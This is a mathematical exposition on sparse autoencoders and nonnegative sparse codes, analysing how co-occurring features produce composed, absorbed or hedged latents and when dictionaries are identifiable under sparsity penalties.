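# Co-occurring features and composed latents in nonnegative sparse codes

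## Nonnegative sparse codes and the problem of composed latents

A nonnegative sparse code writes each vector in a data set as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. Each direction's coefficient is zero if the direction is unused and positive otherwise, so the code never subtracts. In the 1990s, analytical chemists and remote-sensing researchers fitted models of this family to split a measured spectrum into the spectra of the materials behind it. The same idea is now a common way to study neural networks. A small auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns a dictionary from the larger network's internal activations.

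Researchers want such a dictionary because single neurons are poor units of analysis. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their working explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. SAEs attempt to separate these features. The ones they trained on a layer of 512 neurons had dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions.

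Two features that often occur together are a problem for nonnegative sparse codes. A dictionary with one entry for their sum can reproduce the data as well as a dictionary with a separate entry for each, and it can do so with fewer active entries.

A feature is an underlying direction that generated the data. Researchers know the features in a synthetic experiment but can only presume them in a language model. A latent is one learned unit of the autoencoder. It has an activation, which changes from one data point to the next, and an atom, the fixed dictionary direction that the activation multiplies. A data point's code is the list of all its latent activations. Bricken and colleagues also call the learned units "features", which makes it hard to ask whether the units match the underlying features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes latents from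 features.

### The model and its training loss

In its simplest form the model is

x = Dz, with z ≥ 0.

Here x is the data vector, the columns of the matrix D are the atoms, and z is the code, most of whose entries are zero. With all data points side by side as columns, this becomes X = DZ. This is called semi-nonnegative factorization because only Z must be nonnegative, while the entries of D may have either sign. Classical nonnegative matrix factorization constrains both factors to be nonnegative. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats the semi-nonnegative version as a simple extension of the classical one, since many results on when the true factors can be recovered also apply to it.

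An SAE has two halves:

encoder: z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

The ReLU, or rectifier, replaces every negative number with zero, so the code is nonnegative. The entries of D can have either sign. Apart from the bias b, which is equivalent to shifting the data, the decoder is the model x = Dz with some error allowed.

The factorization X = DZ leaves out the encoder's restrictions. It permits any nonnegative codes, whereas an SAE has to compute each code in one pass, using a matrix multiplication, a shift and a rectifier. Bricken and colleagues describe this as a linear approximation to more powerful sparse coding algorithms. A dictionary might therefore fit the data only with codes that no such encoder can produce. For the simplest composed latents, encoders that produce the required codes do exist, and they are given explicitly below.

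Training minimises, on average over the data,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a weight λ that the experimenter chooses. The aim is to keep L0, the number of active latents, small, but a count has no useful gradient for training, so the loss uses L1 instead. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number K of latents active on each input. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives a general loss that covers both designs, with the sparsity term set to zero for TopK. Training a TopK autoencoder still creates pressure towards sparsity, because replacing two active latents with one frees a slot for something else.

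Both losses measure reconstruction and sparsity. They favor atoms that match the features only to the extent that those features give the sparsest good reconstruction.

### Harmless ambiguities and mixing

Doubling the length of an atom and halving its latent's activations leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves that latent's contribution to the L1 penalty. Without a constraint on atom length, training would keep lengthening atoms and shrinking activations indefinitely. To prevent this, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, reset every decoder column to length one at each training step. Bricken and colleagues impose the same constraint.

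Rescaling is one case of a general ambiguity. For any invertible matrix Q,

DZ = (DQ)(Q⁻¹Z),

so the dictionary DQ with the codes Q⁻¹Z fits the data exactly as well as the original pair. If Q only reorders the columns or multiplies them by positive numbers, no one need care: the latents carry different labels or different units, and each still fires on the same data points. Fu and colleagues call these ambiguities unavoidable but inconsequential in most applications. A factorization counts as identifiable when they are the only ones left.

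Mixing atoms, by contrast, can change what a latent detects. For example, Q can keep the atom d₁ and replace d₂ with d₁ + d₂, which turns the code (z₁, z₂) into (z₁ − z₂, z₂). The first latent then fires on a different set of data points, so its description has to change. Nonnegativity permits the new dictionary if z₁ ≥ z₂ on every data point, and rules it out otherwise. In general, which mixtures are permitted depends on the geometry of the codes that occur in the data.

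Fu and colleagues assume no more atoms than the data have dimensions, but SAEs usually have many more. With that many atoms, dictionaries that no matrix Q generates can also fit the data, so the identity above understates how much the dictionary can vary.

### The running example: "starts with S" and "short"

In the absorption paper, Chanin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a spelling example. Let f₁ be a feature for tokens that start with the letter S (a token is the word or word fragment that a language model reads as one unit), and let f₂ be a feature for the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, f₁ fires whenever f₂ does, and often when f₂ does not. The two form a nested pair, with f₁ as the parent and f₂ as the child. Suppose that they are perpendicular directions of length one and that each has strength one whenever it fires. We ignore the tokens' other features.

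| | Atomic dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Atom of latent 1 | f₁ ("starts with S") | f₁ ("starts with S") |
| Atom of latent 2 | f₂ ("short") | (f₁ + f₂)/√2 (both) |
| Code for another S word, x = f₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short", x = f₁ + f₂ | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs perfectly, and the absorbed one needs fewer active latents. The factor of √2 appears because f₁ + f₂ has length √2 but its atom is scaled to unit length, so the latent's activation must be larger by the same factor.

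An ordinary SAE encoder can produce the absorbed codes. Give latent 1 the encoder row f₁ − f₂, give latent 2 the row √2·f₂, and set the biases to zero. On a different S word the first latent reads 1 and the second reads 0. On "short" the parent's contribution to latent 1 and the child's cancel, and the latent stays off. There is also a continuum between the two columns of the table. Chanin and colleagues subtract only a fraction δ of f₂ in the encoder and add the same fraction of f₁ to the child's atom, and they prove that reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1. (They leave the child's atom unnormalised, so in their version the child's latent always fires at 1.)

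Latent 1 has the same atom in both dictionaries, so someone who inspects only the atom finds the pure "starts with S" direction and has no reason to suspect a problem. The problem is that in the absorbed dictionary, the latent fires only on tokens that start with S *and are not "short"*. A larger vocabulary could add many more such exceptions.

This matters because people hope to use latents to watch a network for particular features and to change its behaviour in predictable ways, two of the uses that Bricken and colleagues list. A latent that fails to fire when its feature is present is an unreliable detector, and Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where a user needs to know that a latent tracks the whole of what it seems to track. Researchers commonly interpret a latent by reading the examples on which it fires most strongly, which can expose false alarms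 but not misses. Interventions can fail for the same reason. Switching off latent 1 on the word "short" does nothing, since it was already off, and the parent's direction is still present through latent 2. Chanin and colleagues found the same failure to fire on "short" in a published SAE for Google's Gemma 2 model.

### Sums, absorption, hedging and splitting

Four phenomena go by similar descriptions in this literature and have different causes.

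- A latent for a sum has an atom that is a positive combination of two or more features, such as "red" plus "square". It may stand beside latents for the separate features or replace them, and the features need not be nested.
- Absorption happens to nested pairs: the child's latent takes over the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stays silent when the child is present. Sparsity pressure causes it, and it gets worse as the autoencoder gets wider.
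- Hedging happens when an autoencoder has too few latents to give two correlated features one each, so that a latent which mainly tracks one of them picks up a share of the other. Squared error causes it, because a bit of both features reconstructs the data better than one feature alone, and it gets worse as the autoencoder gets narrower.
- Feature splitting is the replacement of one latent in a narrow autoencoder by several more specific ones in a wider autoencoder, as when "starts with L" becomes a latent for capital L and another for lowercase l. The specific latents can still cover the general feature between them, in which case a user who finds them all has lost little.

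The categories overlap. In an absorbed pair, the child's latent represents the sum of the parent and child features. Chanin and colleagues also class absorption as a harmful kind of splitting, in which the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs where its feature is present.

The distinction between absorption and hedging matters more in practice. *Feature Hedging* separates them by which weights change. Hedging mixes the second feature into both the encoder and the decoder of a latent, while absorption alters the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder. Absorption increases with SAE width and hedging decreases, so narrowing an SAE to reduce absorption increases hedging.

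### Where the worry came from

The colour-and-shape examples in this discussion are older than SAEs. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, borrowed them from a 1989 paper by the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe on how neurons might represent coloured shapes. One possible code has a neuron for every pair, such as red circle or red square. A compositional code has separate neurons for colours and shapes, and represents a red square by activating "red" and "square" together. With five colours and three shapes, the compositional code needs eight neurons instead of fifteen, but activates two per object instead of one.

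Olah saw the pair code as useful, not as a mistake, because it lets a later neuron pick out black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles. No linear function of separate colour and shape features can do this. He also pointed out that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) would easily find "red" in the pair code, although the code has no "red" feature. So showing that a concept is linearly readable does not establish which dictionary a network uses.

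Later SAE results looked much like pair codes. Bricken and colleagues found latents for "the" in mathematical prose and, in a wider dictionary, latents for "the" in narrower branches of mathematics. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that each responded mainly to "the" in a particular context. They conjectured that language models contain a large set of very specific features in tight clusters, and that a narrow dictionary summarizes them coarsely.

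Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, proposed instead that the loss function produces the latents for pairs of features. His example has three features, two common and one rare, and an autoencoder with three latents. The autoencoder could assign one latent to each feature, but it could also use one latent for the first common feature alone, another for the second alone, and the third for the two together. Whenever the common features coincide, one latent then fires in place of two, which lowers the L1 penalty. The rare feature has no latent, so reconstruction error increases each time it appears. If the feature is rare enough and λ is high enough, the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added error. The resulting dictionary misses the rare feature and contains a latent that looks like a single feature but represents a combination of two.

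Till doubted that adding latents would fix the problem. If the two common features vary in relative strength, an autoencoder can use its extra latents to represent the same pair in other proportions. On his account, the contextual latents for "the" are combinations of "the" with "mathematical prose" or "topology", and they multiply with width because a wider dictionary has room for rarer combinations. Both accounts predict clusters of similar atoms that become finer as the dictionary grows, so observing such clusters isn't enough to tell which account is right.

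Till gave an argument but no experiment. One reader asked whether any encoder could do what he described, and another supplied one. For perpendicular features A and B, this encoder has three latents with weights A − B, B − A and A + B, and a bias of −1 on the third. The inputs A, B and A + B then activate exactly one latent each. This works because the features fire at a fixed strength; an input of 2A would activate both the first and third latents. Till's argument relies on a similar assumption, that the two features co-occur in roughly fixed proportions. Experiments are needed to show how much composition remains without it.

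Anders and colleagues turned the colours and shapes into synthetic training data, and a commenter on their post raised a harder objection. In their basic design, every data vector combines one member of one set with one member of another. The commenter pointed out that the same vectors could have come from different underlying directions, and that the training data don't show which directions the experimenters had in mind. An SAE that returns the pairs has therefore made no error that could be detected from the data. Evan Anders agreed that the data could be generated either way, but argued that composed latents are a real loss for language models. Given latents for "the" in context A, in context B and in context C, he saw no way to work back to "the".

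## Which alternative dictionaries nonnegativity allows

The commenter objected that other underlying directions could have produced the colour-and-shape vectors. A geometric test determines which other directions could have done so, given the codes that occur in the data. The test assumes perfect reconstruction and requires only that the codes be nonnegative. Sparsity is then used to compare the dictionaries that pass.

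### The cone criterion

Let D have r atoms, none of them a linear combination of the others. Such a D has full column rank, which is possible only if the data have at least r dimensions. Suppose also that the codes vary in all r directions, so that no fixed linear equation holds between the activations. Now let D′ be another dictionary of r atoms that reproduces the same data with codes Z′. Its atoms have to span the same r-dimensional space as the atoms of D, so each new atom is some combination of the old ones. With these combinations as the columns of an invertible matrix M,

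D′ = DM.

Since DZ = D′Z′ = DMZ′ and D has full column rank, Z = MZ′, and the new codes can only be

Z′ = M⁻¹Z.

The remaining requirement is that the new code z′ = M⁻¹z has no negative entries for any code z in the data. Since z = Mz′, this holds exactly when every such z is a nonnegative combination of the columns of M. The set of all nonnegative combinations of these columns is cone(M), and the code cone is the set of all nonnegative combinations of the codes in the data. So D′ = DM reproduces the data with nonnegative codes exactly when cone(M) contains the code cone.

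*A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) describes classical nonnegative factorization in a similar way. Each factorization corresponds to a cone that encloses the data and lies inside the region where all coordinates are nonnegative. The cone of a signed dictionary only has to enclose the data.

The rows of M⁻¹ are easier to use for calculations by hand. Each row gives one new latent's activation as a weighted sum of the true feature activations, such as z₁ − z₂. Nonnegativity allows the dictionary if none of these sums is negative on any data point.

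The SAE encoder adds no further restriction, so an ordinary SAE can represent any dictionary that passes the test, although training may not find it. Because D has full column rank, its pseudo-inverse D⁺ satisfies D⁺D = I. An encoder with weights M⁻¹D⁺ and zero biases therefore returns M⁻¹z, which the rectifier leaves unchanged because its entries are all nonnegative.

### Widening the cone

M may have negative entries, because the atoms of D′ can point anywhere. Take two features with directions A and B, and let

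M = [[1, −ε], [−ε, 1]], with 0 < ε < 1.

The new atoms are A − εB and B − εA, each tilted away from the other feature. The inverse is

M⁻¹ = 1/(1 − ε²) · [[1, ε], [ε, 1]],

which has no negative entries, so M⁻¹z ≥ 0 for every nonnegative z. With ε = 0.1, for example, a pure sample of A goes from the code (1, 0) to roughly (1.010, 0.101), and indeed 1.010(A − 0.1B) + 0.101(B − 0.1A) = A up to rounding.

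Nonnegativity cannot rule out this dictionary on any data set, even one with pure samples of every feature and every combination at every strength. The same change works on any two atoms in a larger dictionary, so requiring nonnegative codes is never enough by itself to make a signed dictionary of two or more atoms identifiable.

The widened dictionary gives denser codes, because a sample in which A fires without B needs both latents. If such samples occur, a preference for few active latents would rule out the widened dictionary.

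In classical factorization the atoms must be nonnegative too, which limits the widening, so A − εB is not allowed if B has a positive entry where A has a zero. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, describe this limit geometrically. After rescaling, the atoms are the corners of a shape that must enclose the data and stay within an outer boundary set by nonnegativity. With two atoms, both the data and the outer boundary are line segments, and the factorization is unique exactly when the segments coincide. Fu and colleagues note that uniqueness in the classical problem requires zeros in both factors. A signed dictionary has no outer boundary, so its atoms can always be widened further.

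*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has an extreme case, in which all the data lie on one line: x = av, where v has length one and a may have either sign. The obvious dictionary is {v, −v}, with one active latent per sample. But pick any direction u perpendicular to v and use the atoms

cos θ · v + sin θ · u and cos θ · v − sin θ · u,

together with their negatives. For positive a, an activation of a/(2 cos θ) on each of these two atoms gives av exactly, because the u parts cancel. For negative a, the two opposite atoms do the same job. Every θ between 0 and 90 degrees works, and near 90 degrees no atom points anywhere near v. A TopK autoencoder with K of at least two has no reason to avoid these solutions on such data, since its loss does not charge for the second latent.

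Choosing a dictionary therefore requires something besides nonnegativity. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) note more generally in *Convex Efficient Coding* that matrix factorization is a useful problem only with additional constraints or a penalty. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017) observe in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that the same model can be identifiable under one selection rule and not under another. Their rule fixes the sum of each latent's activations over the data and minimises the determinant of DᵀD. It recovers full-rank dictionaries with entries of any sign, if the codes are spread widely enough.

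### The nested pair

Let A be the parent and B the child, as with "starts with S" and "short". If both fire at strength one, the only codes are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The code cone is the wedge between the A axis and the diagonal, and

M = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

spans exactly that wedge. Its atoms are A and A + B, which is the absorbed dictionary again. Every sample has one active latent, and no dictionary can do better on samples that are not zero.

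Fixed strengths are a special case. Let the samples be x = aA + bB, with b = 0 when the child is absent, and let ρ be the largest value of b/a in the data. With the atoms A and A + cB,

aA + bB = (a − b/c)A + (b/c)(A + cB).

The first coefficient stays nonnegative if b/a ≤ c on every sample, so any c ≥ ρ works. When the child is present, both latents fire unless b/a = c, which has probability zero if the ratio varies continuously. In that case, all these dictionaries have the same L0 as the atomic dictionary, with one active latent when the parent fires alone and two when the child is also present.

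As c grows, the second atom turns towards B, and it can go on past B. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the identity for the other side:

aA + bB = (a + λb)A + b(B − λA), for any λ ≥ 0.

This one holds for any ratio of strengths, because a + λb cannot be negative. The table shows four choices of second atom for data with ρ = 1, with the atoms left unnormalised to simplify the arithmetic.

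| Second atom | Code for 2A | Code for 2A + B | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 and 2 |
| A + 2B | (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 and 2 |
| B | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 and 2 |
| B − A | (2, 0) | (3, 1) | 1 and 2 |

If A and B are perpendicular unit vectors, the second atom can point anywhere from 45 degrees up to, but not including, 180 degrees away from A. The true child direction is at 90 degrees, but counting active latents does not single it out. The L1 penalty does distinguish between these dictionaries, as the next section shows.

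Peng and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that both latents in their alternatives fire on exactly the same inputs as the true features. This also holds for A + cB whenever c is greater than ρ, because the parent's activation drops from a to a − b/c but stays above zero. The parent's activation can reach zero only when c = ρ, and then only on samples where b/a is at its maximum. With fixed strengths, b/a is at its maximum on every child sample, which is why absorption is complete in the spelling example. When strengths vary and the fit is exact, composition usually produces a wrong atom and weakens the parent's activation, but rarely reduces it to zero.

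The available alternatives depend heavily on the largest ratio ρ, which one unusual sample can change. If the child is never stronger than the parent, A + B is available. If the ratio has no upper limit, no atom of the form A + cB survives, and only those of the form B − λA remain. Peng and colleagues allow the child to be much stronger than the parent.

Gillis and Rajkó prove that a classical nonnegative factorization cannot be unique when one feature's support, the set of samples on which it fires, contains another's. This applies to parent and child features, because the child fires only on samples where the parent does. They prove it by subtracting a small multiple of the child's activations from the parent's and adding the same multiple of the parent's atom to the child's to compensate. In a sparse code, this change is a small amount of absorption, because the parent's latent fires less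 strongly when the child is present.

A parent feature that never fires alone is even easier to lose. Suppose that "starts with L" always occurs with either "capital L" or "lowercase l", and that all three features have strength one when active. Two latents, one for each sum of parent and child, can reconstruct every sample with one active latent, while the atomic dictionary needs three latents, two of them active per sample. This is feature splitting, and nonnegativity does not prevent it. Peng and colleagues point out that two features that always occur together cannot be disentangled. If their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, the data contain only one direction for the pair.

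### What nonnegativity removes

Suppose now that B sometimes fires without A. The dictionary {A, A + B} can reproduce such a sample only as

B = (A + B) − A,

with a coefficient of −1 on A, so it fails the test. In the cone picture, the code (0, 1) lies outside the wedge.

The same reasoning excludes composed latents more generally. Suppose A and B each fire alone somewhere in the data, and a dictionary of r atoms passes the cone test. Its cone then contains both A and B, so any atom A + cB with c > 0 would lie strictly between them. But the atoms are linearly independent, so each is an edge of the cone, and an edge cannot lie strictly between two other directions in the cone. The dictionary therefore has no atom A + cB. The same argument excludes positive combinations of three or more features if each fires alone. Widened atoms such as A − εB are still allowed because they lie outside the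 cone generated by the features.

A code with signed activations would not have this protection. The example below uses two binary features with the probabilities shown. Neither feature fires on the remaining 60 percent of samples.

| Sample | Probability | Active latents with {A, B} | Active latents with {A, A + B}, signed codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
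| A and B | 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| Average over all samples | | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With signed codes, the composed dictionary uses one fewer active latent when the features coincide and one more when B fires alone, so it is sparser on average if P(A and B) exceeds P(B alone). With nonnegative codes, it doesn't fit the data. The nonnegativity constraint is therefore an advantage for correlated features that sometimes occur separately.

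Peng and colleagues illustrate the exclusion with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a lone tree, this person needs another word, "nosidewalk", and has to use both. The example also shows that a nonnegative code can subtract if the dictionary contains a negative atom. Even so, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" cannot describe a sidewalk without a tree. In the table's example, imitating the signed code takes a third latent with the atom −A, and the average number of active latents stays at 0.45. It is better to use the third latent to form the dictionary {A, B, A + B}, which needs only one active latent on every nonzero sample and lowers the average to 0.40. This is the composed latent that Till worried about, and the edge argument does not rule it out because the dictionary is now larger than the number of features.

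In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) argue that codes should be signed because nonnegative ones waste capacity on pairs of opposite atoms, d and −d. They replaced TopK with a version that keeps the K activations of largest absolute value. On synthetic data, the average similarity between matched atoms from separate training runs rose from 0.606 to 0.935. But they drew the true activations from a symmetric distribution, so half were negative, which suits a signed code. They also gave the features no tendency to occur together. The experiment therefore doesn't test the trade in the table above, where all the activations are positive and a subtraction makes a composed latent possible.

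This exclusion applies only when reconstruction must be exact. If A and B are perpendicular unit vectors, the closest approximation to B alone that {A, A + B} allows with nonnegative codes is ½(A + B), which has a squared error of 0.5. Training an autoencoder can still produce this dictionary if samples of B alone are rare enough and the composed latent lowers the loss enough on other samples.

### Colours and shapes

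In the colour-and-shape data, each sample is x = cᵢ + sⱼ, the sum of one of five colours and one of three shapes, so colours and shapes always appear together. The eight directions are linearly independent, and all fifteen pairs are equally likely. Nonnegativity allows a dictionary with one atom per colour and one per shape, and also a dictionary with one atom per pair. As in Olah's neural codes, the pair dictionary needs more latents (fifteen instead of eight), but only one is active per sample instead of two.

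There is a second freedom, which leaves the codes exactly as they were. For any vector v,

(cᵢ + v) + (sⱼ − v) = cᵢ + sⱼ,

so one can add v to every colour atom and subtract it from every shape atom. It works because the total colour activation equals the total shape activation on every sample. The codes therefore obey a linear equation, and the assumption that they vary in all directions fails. With all fifteen pairs present this is the only such equation, so the shift is the only change to the atoms that leaves the codes alone. The vector v can even point outside the space that the original atoms span.

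In the absorbed dictionary, the parent's latent had the right atom but fired on the wrong samples. Here the "red" latent fires on exactly the red samples, but its atom could be almost any vector. Adding that atom to make a representation redder would also add v.

Some shifts also reduce the number of latents needed. If v = s₁, the direction for "circle", the circle atom becomes s₁ − s₁ = 0 and its latent can be removed. The colour atoms become "red circle", "blue circle" and so on, while the two remaining shape atoms convert a circle into another shape. If the decoder bias represents a default colour and a default shape, another latent can be removed.

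| Dictionary | Latents | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate colours and shapes | 8 | 2 |
| Coloured circles, plus two shape changes | 7 | 1.67 |
| Bias at c₁ + s₁, plus changes from it | 6 | 1.47 |
| All pairs | 15 | 1 |

So on these data the atomic dictionary is neither the smallest nor the sparsest. In the comments on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Evan Anders conceded that the SAE trained on his first data set was not really learning composed features, and the calculation supports this.

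Independent strengths remove the freedom to shift the atoms. Let x = a·cᵢ + b·sⱼ, with a sometimes larger than b and sometimes smaller. With the old codes, the shifted atoms give x + (a − b)v. If v is outside the span of the original atoms, the shift fails because every sample lies inside that span. If v is inside the span, other latents would have to cancel a surplus of v when a > b and make up a shortfall when a < b. At least one latent that should be zero would then have to be positive in one case and negative in the other, which nonnegativity forbids.

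The pair dictionary also fails, because any sum of pair atoms contains equal amounts of colour and shape. Adding the separate colours and shapes back to the dictionary fixes this. For instance, 2c₁ + s₁ = (c₁ + s₁) + c₁. But that takes two active latents, as many as the atomic code, so the pairs no longer reduce L0.

### More features than dimensions

When D has more atoms than dimensions, as in most SAEs, it cannot have full column rank, so DZ = DMZ′ no longer implies Z = MZ′. We can still test a dictionary D′ directly on the data, since it works if every x lies in cone(D′).

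That test is easy to pass. In d dimensions, take the d coordinate directions and one more atom along (−1, …, −1). Every vector is a nonnegative combination of these d + 1 atoms, so they reproduce any data set exactly. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) proves that exact factorization with signed atoms can be computed in polynomial time. However, a code over these d + 1 atoms can have as many as d active latents. Once the dictionary is this large, the restriction comes from the limit of K active latents, which requires each x to lie in a cone with at most K atoms as its edges. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes SAE reconstructions in these terms, as points in a sparse nonnegative span.

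Even a fixed dictionary can leave the codes undetermined. Suppose three features lie in a plane, with f₁ and f₂ perpendicular and f₃ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2. The vector 2f₁ + f₂ then has the codes (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, √2), both nonnegative with two active latents. Similarly, the vector f₁ + f₂ could be f₁ and f₂ firing together or f₃ firing alone, so no amount of data on these vectors would show whether f₃ is a feature of its own or a composition of the other two. *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) notes that a classical factorization is also typically not unique when its dictionary lacks full column rank.

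Nelson and colleagues prove a version of this for encoders. For some dictionaries, any continuous sparse encoder that uses every atom has an alternative with the same reconstruction accuracy but different active latents on a non-negligible share of inputs. Other dictionaries do not have this property. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) restates the classical result that if the spark exceeds 2K, no vector has two different codes with K or fewer active latents. The three features in the plane have spark 3, so this result guarantees uniqueness only among codes with at most one active latent.

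Even if each dictionary determines its codes uniquely, more than one dictionary might fit the data. Peng and colleagues prove that the true dictionary is unique among a broad class of alternatives. They require every dictionary compared to be well-conditioned, meaning that if it uses at most k latents on any input, no combination of up to 2k of its atoms comes close to cancelling. Suppose the true dictionary has M atoms and uses at most K of them per input. Then no other dictionary can reproduce the data exactly if it (1) has the same M and K, (2) uses fewer than K latents on every input, or (3) has fewer than M atoms and uses fewer than 2K latents on every input.

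The theorem is consistent with the widening argument. When the data meet the theorem's conditions, a widened dictionary needs K + 1 latents on some inputs, so it falls outside the theorem's comparison. The dictionary {A, B, A + B} is also excluded, but because of its atoms rather than the data. Its three atoms are linearly dependent, so it fails the conditioning requirement whenever inputs can have two active latents.

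The theorem also assumes that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. A nested pair violates this assumption because the child never occurs without the parent. Colours and shapes violate it too, because no sample has two colours. The guarantee therefore does not apply in the cases where composed latents are the main concern.

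## When a composed latent costs less than its parts

Several dictionaries usually pass the nonnegativity test, and the sparsity penalty then determines which is preferred. When all atoms have length one, a code's L1 penalty is the length of a route from the origin to the reconstructed vector that follows each active atom in turn, for a distance equal to its coefficient. The shortest route is a straight line, so the L1 penalty is at least the length of the reconstructed vector, and it equals that length only if every active atom points in the same direction as the vector.

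Let A and B be perpendicular features of length one, both active at strength one. Representing A + B with a separate latent for each feature gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single unit-length latent in the direction of A + B gives a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. The composed latent therefore lowers the penalty by about 0.59, regardless of which directions generated the data.

### Tilting the child's atom

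Let A be the parent and B the child in a nested pair, so that the only nonzero samples are A and A + B. Keep the first atom at A and put the second at an angle φ from it:

d = cos φ · A + sin φ · B.

To supply the B in the joint sample, the second latent needs an activation of 1/sin φ. It then also supplies cot φ of A, which leaves 1 − cot φ for the parent's latent. The L1 cost of the joint sample is

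(1 − cot φ) + 1/sin φ = 1 + tan(φ/2).

| Angle φ of the second atom | Parent's latent | Child's latent | L1 on A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120° | 1.58 | 1.15 | 2.73 |
| 90° (atomic) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 75° | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| 60° | 0.42 | 1.15 | 1.58 |
| 45° (absorbed) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Samples of A alone cost 1 at every angle. Below 45° the parent's latent would need a negative activation, so the slide stops there.

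The cost keeps falling as the angle decreases from 90° to 45°. At 90° it is already falling by about 0.017 per degree, so the atomic dictionary isn't a local minimum. An SAE encoder can implement every step of this path, since the partly absorbed encoders from the first section reconstruct both samples exactly at every stage. Any positive λ therefore favors absorption here, and a smaller λ only makes the slope gentler.

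The formula also distinguishes between angles that need the same number of active latents. Every angle in the table except 45° needs two latents for the joint sample, but the L1 penalties differ. They are highest for atoms on the far side of B, such as the direction of B − A. L1 also removes the freedom to widen the cone. With the atoms A − 0.1B and B − 0.1A, scaled to length one, a pure sample of A has a penalty of 1.12 instead of 1. Because L1 favors codes with a small sum of activations, it discourages atoms that are too far apart, but it also pulls the atoms of co-occurring features too close together.

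Chanin and colleagues prove the nested case in an appendix to the absorption paper. They use the partly absorbed dictionaries from the first section, which add a fraction δ of the parent's direction to the child's atom. Let p₁₁ be the probability that both features fire and p₁₀ the probability that the parent fires alone. The expected L1 is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀,

which falls steadily as δ goes from 0 to 1.

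Because their child's atom is not held at length one, this exaggerates the saving. At δ = 1 the atom has length √2, so the joint sample appears to cost 1, less than the straight-line distance. Rescaling the atom to length one changes the cost of the joint sample to

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²),

which is the angle formula again, with δ = cot φ. It still falls for every δ from 0 to 1, but to 1.41 instead of 1. The conclusion survives, with about three-fifths of the saving.

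The size of the reduction depends on how often the features fire. In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues use, the parent fires on 25 percent of samples and the child on 5 percent. The average L1 for the pair is 0.30 with the atomic dictionary and 0.271 with the absorbed one, a reduction of about 10 percent. Another child that fired equally often, on other samples where the parent fires, would lower the average by the same amount again if it had its own latent.

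### The best dictionary for two features

The appendix proof compares dictionaries within one family, which leaves open whether a dictionary outside it is better still. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) states the general question as an open problem: when does every minimizer of reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty recover the true directions, and when does it merge the ones that co-occur? The survey is part of MAIS, a repository of problems and draft results. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), MAIS contains a proof that, for two nested features, the best dictionary has one atom on the parent and one on the normalized joint direction.

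Levine notes that AI collaborators helped to write the survey, and AI systems drafted part of the repository too. Fortunately the result doesn't have to rest on that proof, because the straight-line argument gives it in a few steps. Use the loss from Plascencia's experiments,

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

whose λ is half the λ of the loss in the first section for the same balance between error and sparsity. Since L1 is at least the length of x̂, the loss on a sample x is at least

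½‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖x̂‖.

For a given length of x̂, this is smallest when x̂ points along x. If λ is smaller than ‖x‖, the best length is ‖x‖ − λ and the loss is λ‖x‖ − λ²/2. No dictionary can achieve a lower loss on that sample, and only a dictionary with an atom pointing along x can match it. If λ is at least ‖x‖, the best reconstruction is zero.

A nested pair at fixed strength produces only two directions, A and A + B, so with two latents and λ below 1, the absorbed dictionary is the only one that reaches the minimum on both samples. An ordinary SAE can also reach the minimum here, in a single encoder pass. With a bias of −λ on each latent, the absorbing encoder from the first section returns exactly the slightly shortened codes that an ideal optimizer would find.

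The argument extends to any data set with a finite number of directions. If the autoencoder has enough latents to give each direction its own, it minimizes L1 by memorizing them all. For the colour-and-shape data with fixed strengths, the L1 norm of each sample's code is √2 with fifteen pair atoms and 2 with the eight atomic directions. In a chain of k perpendicular nested features, the code for the sample on which all of them fire has an L1 norm of √k if that sample has its own latent and k if it is represented by atomic latents.

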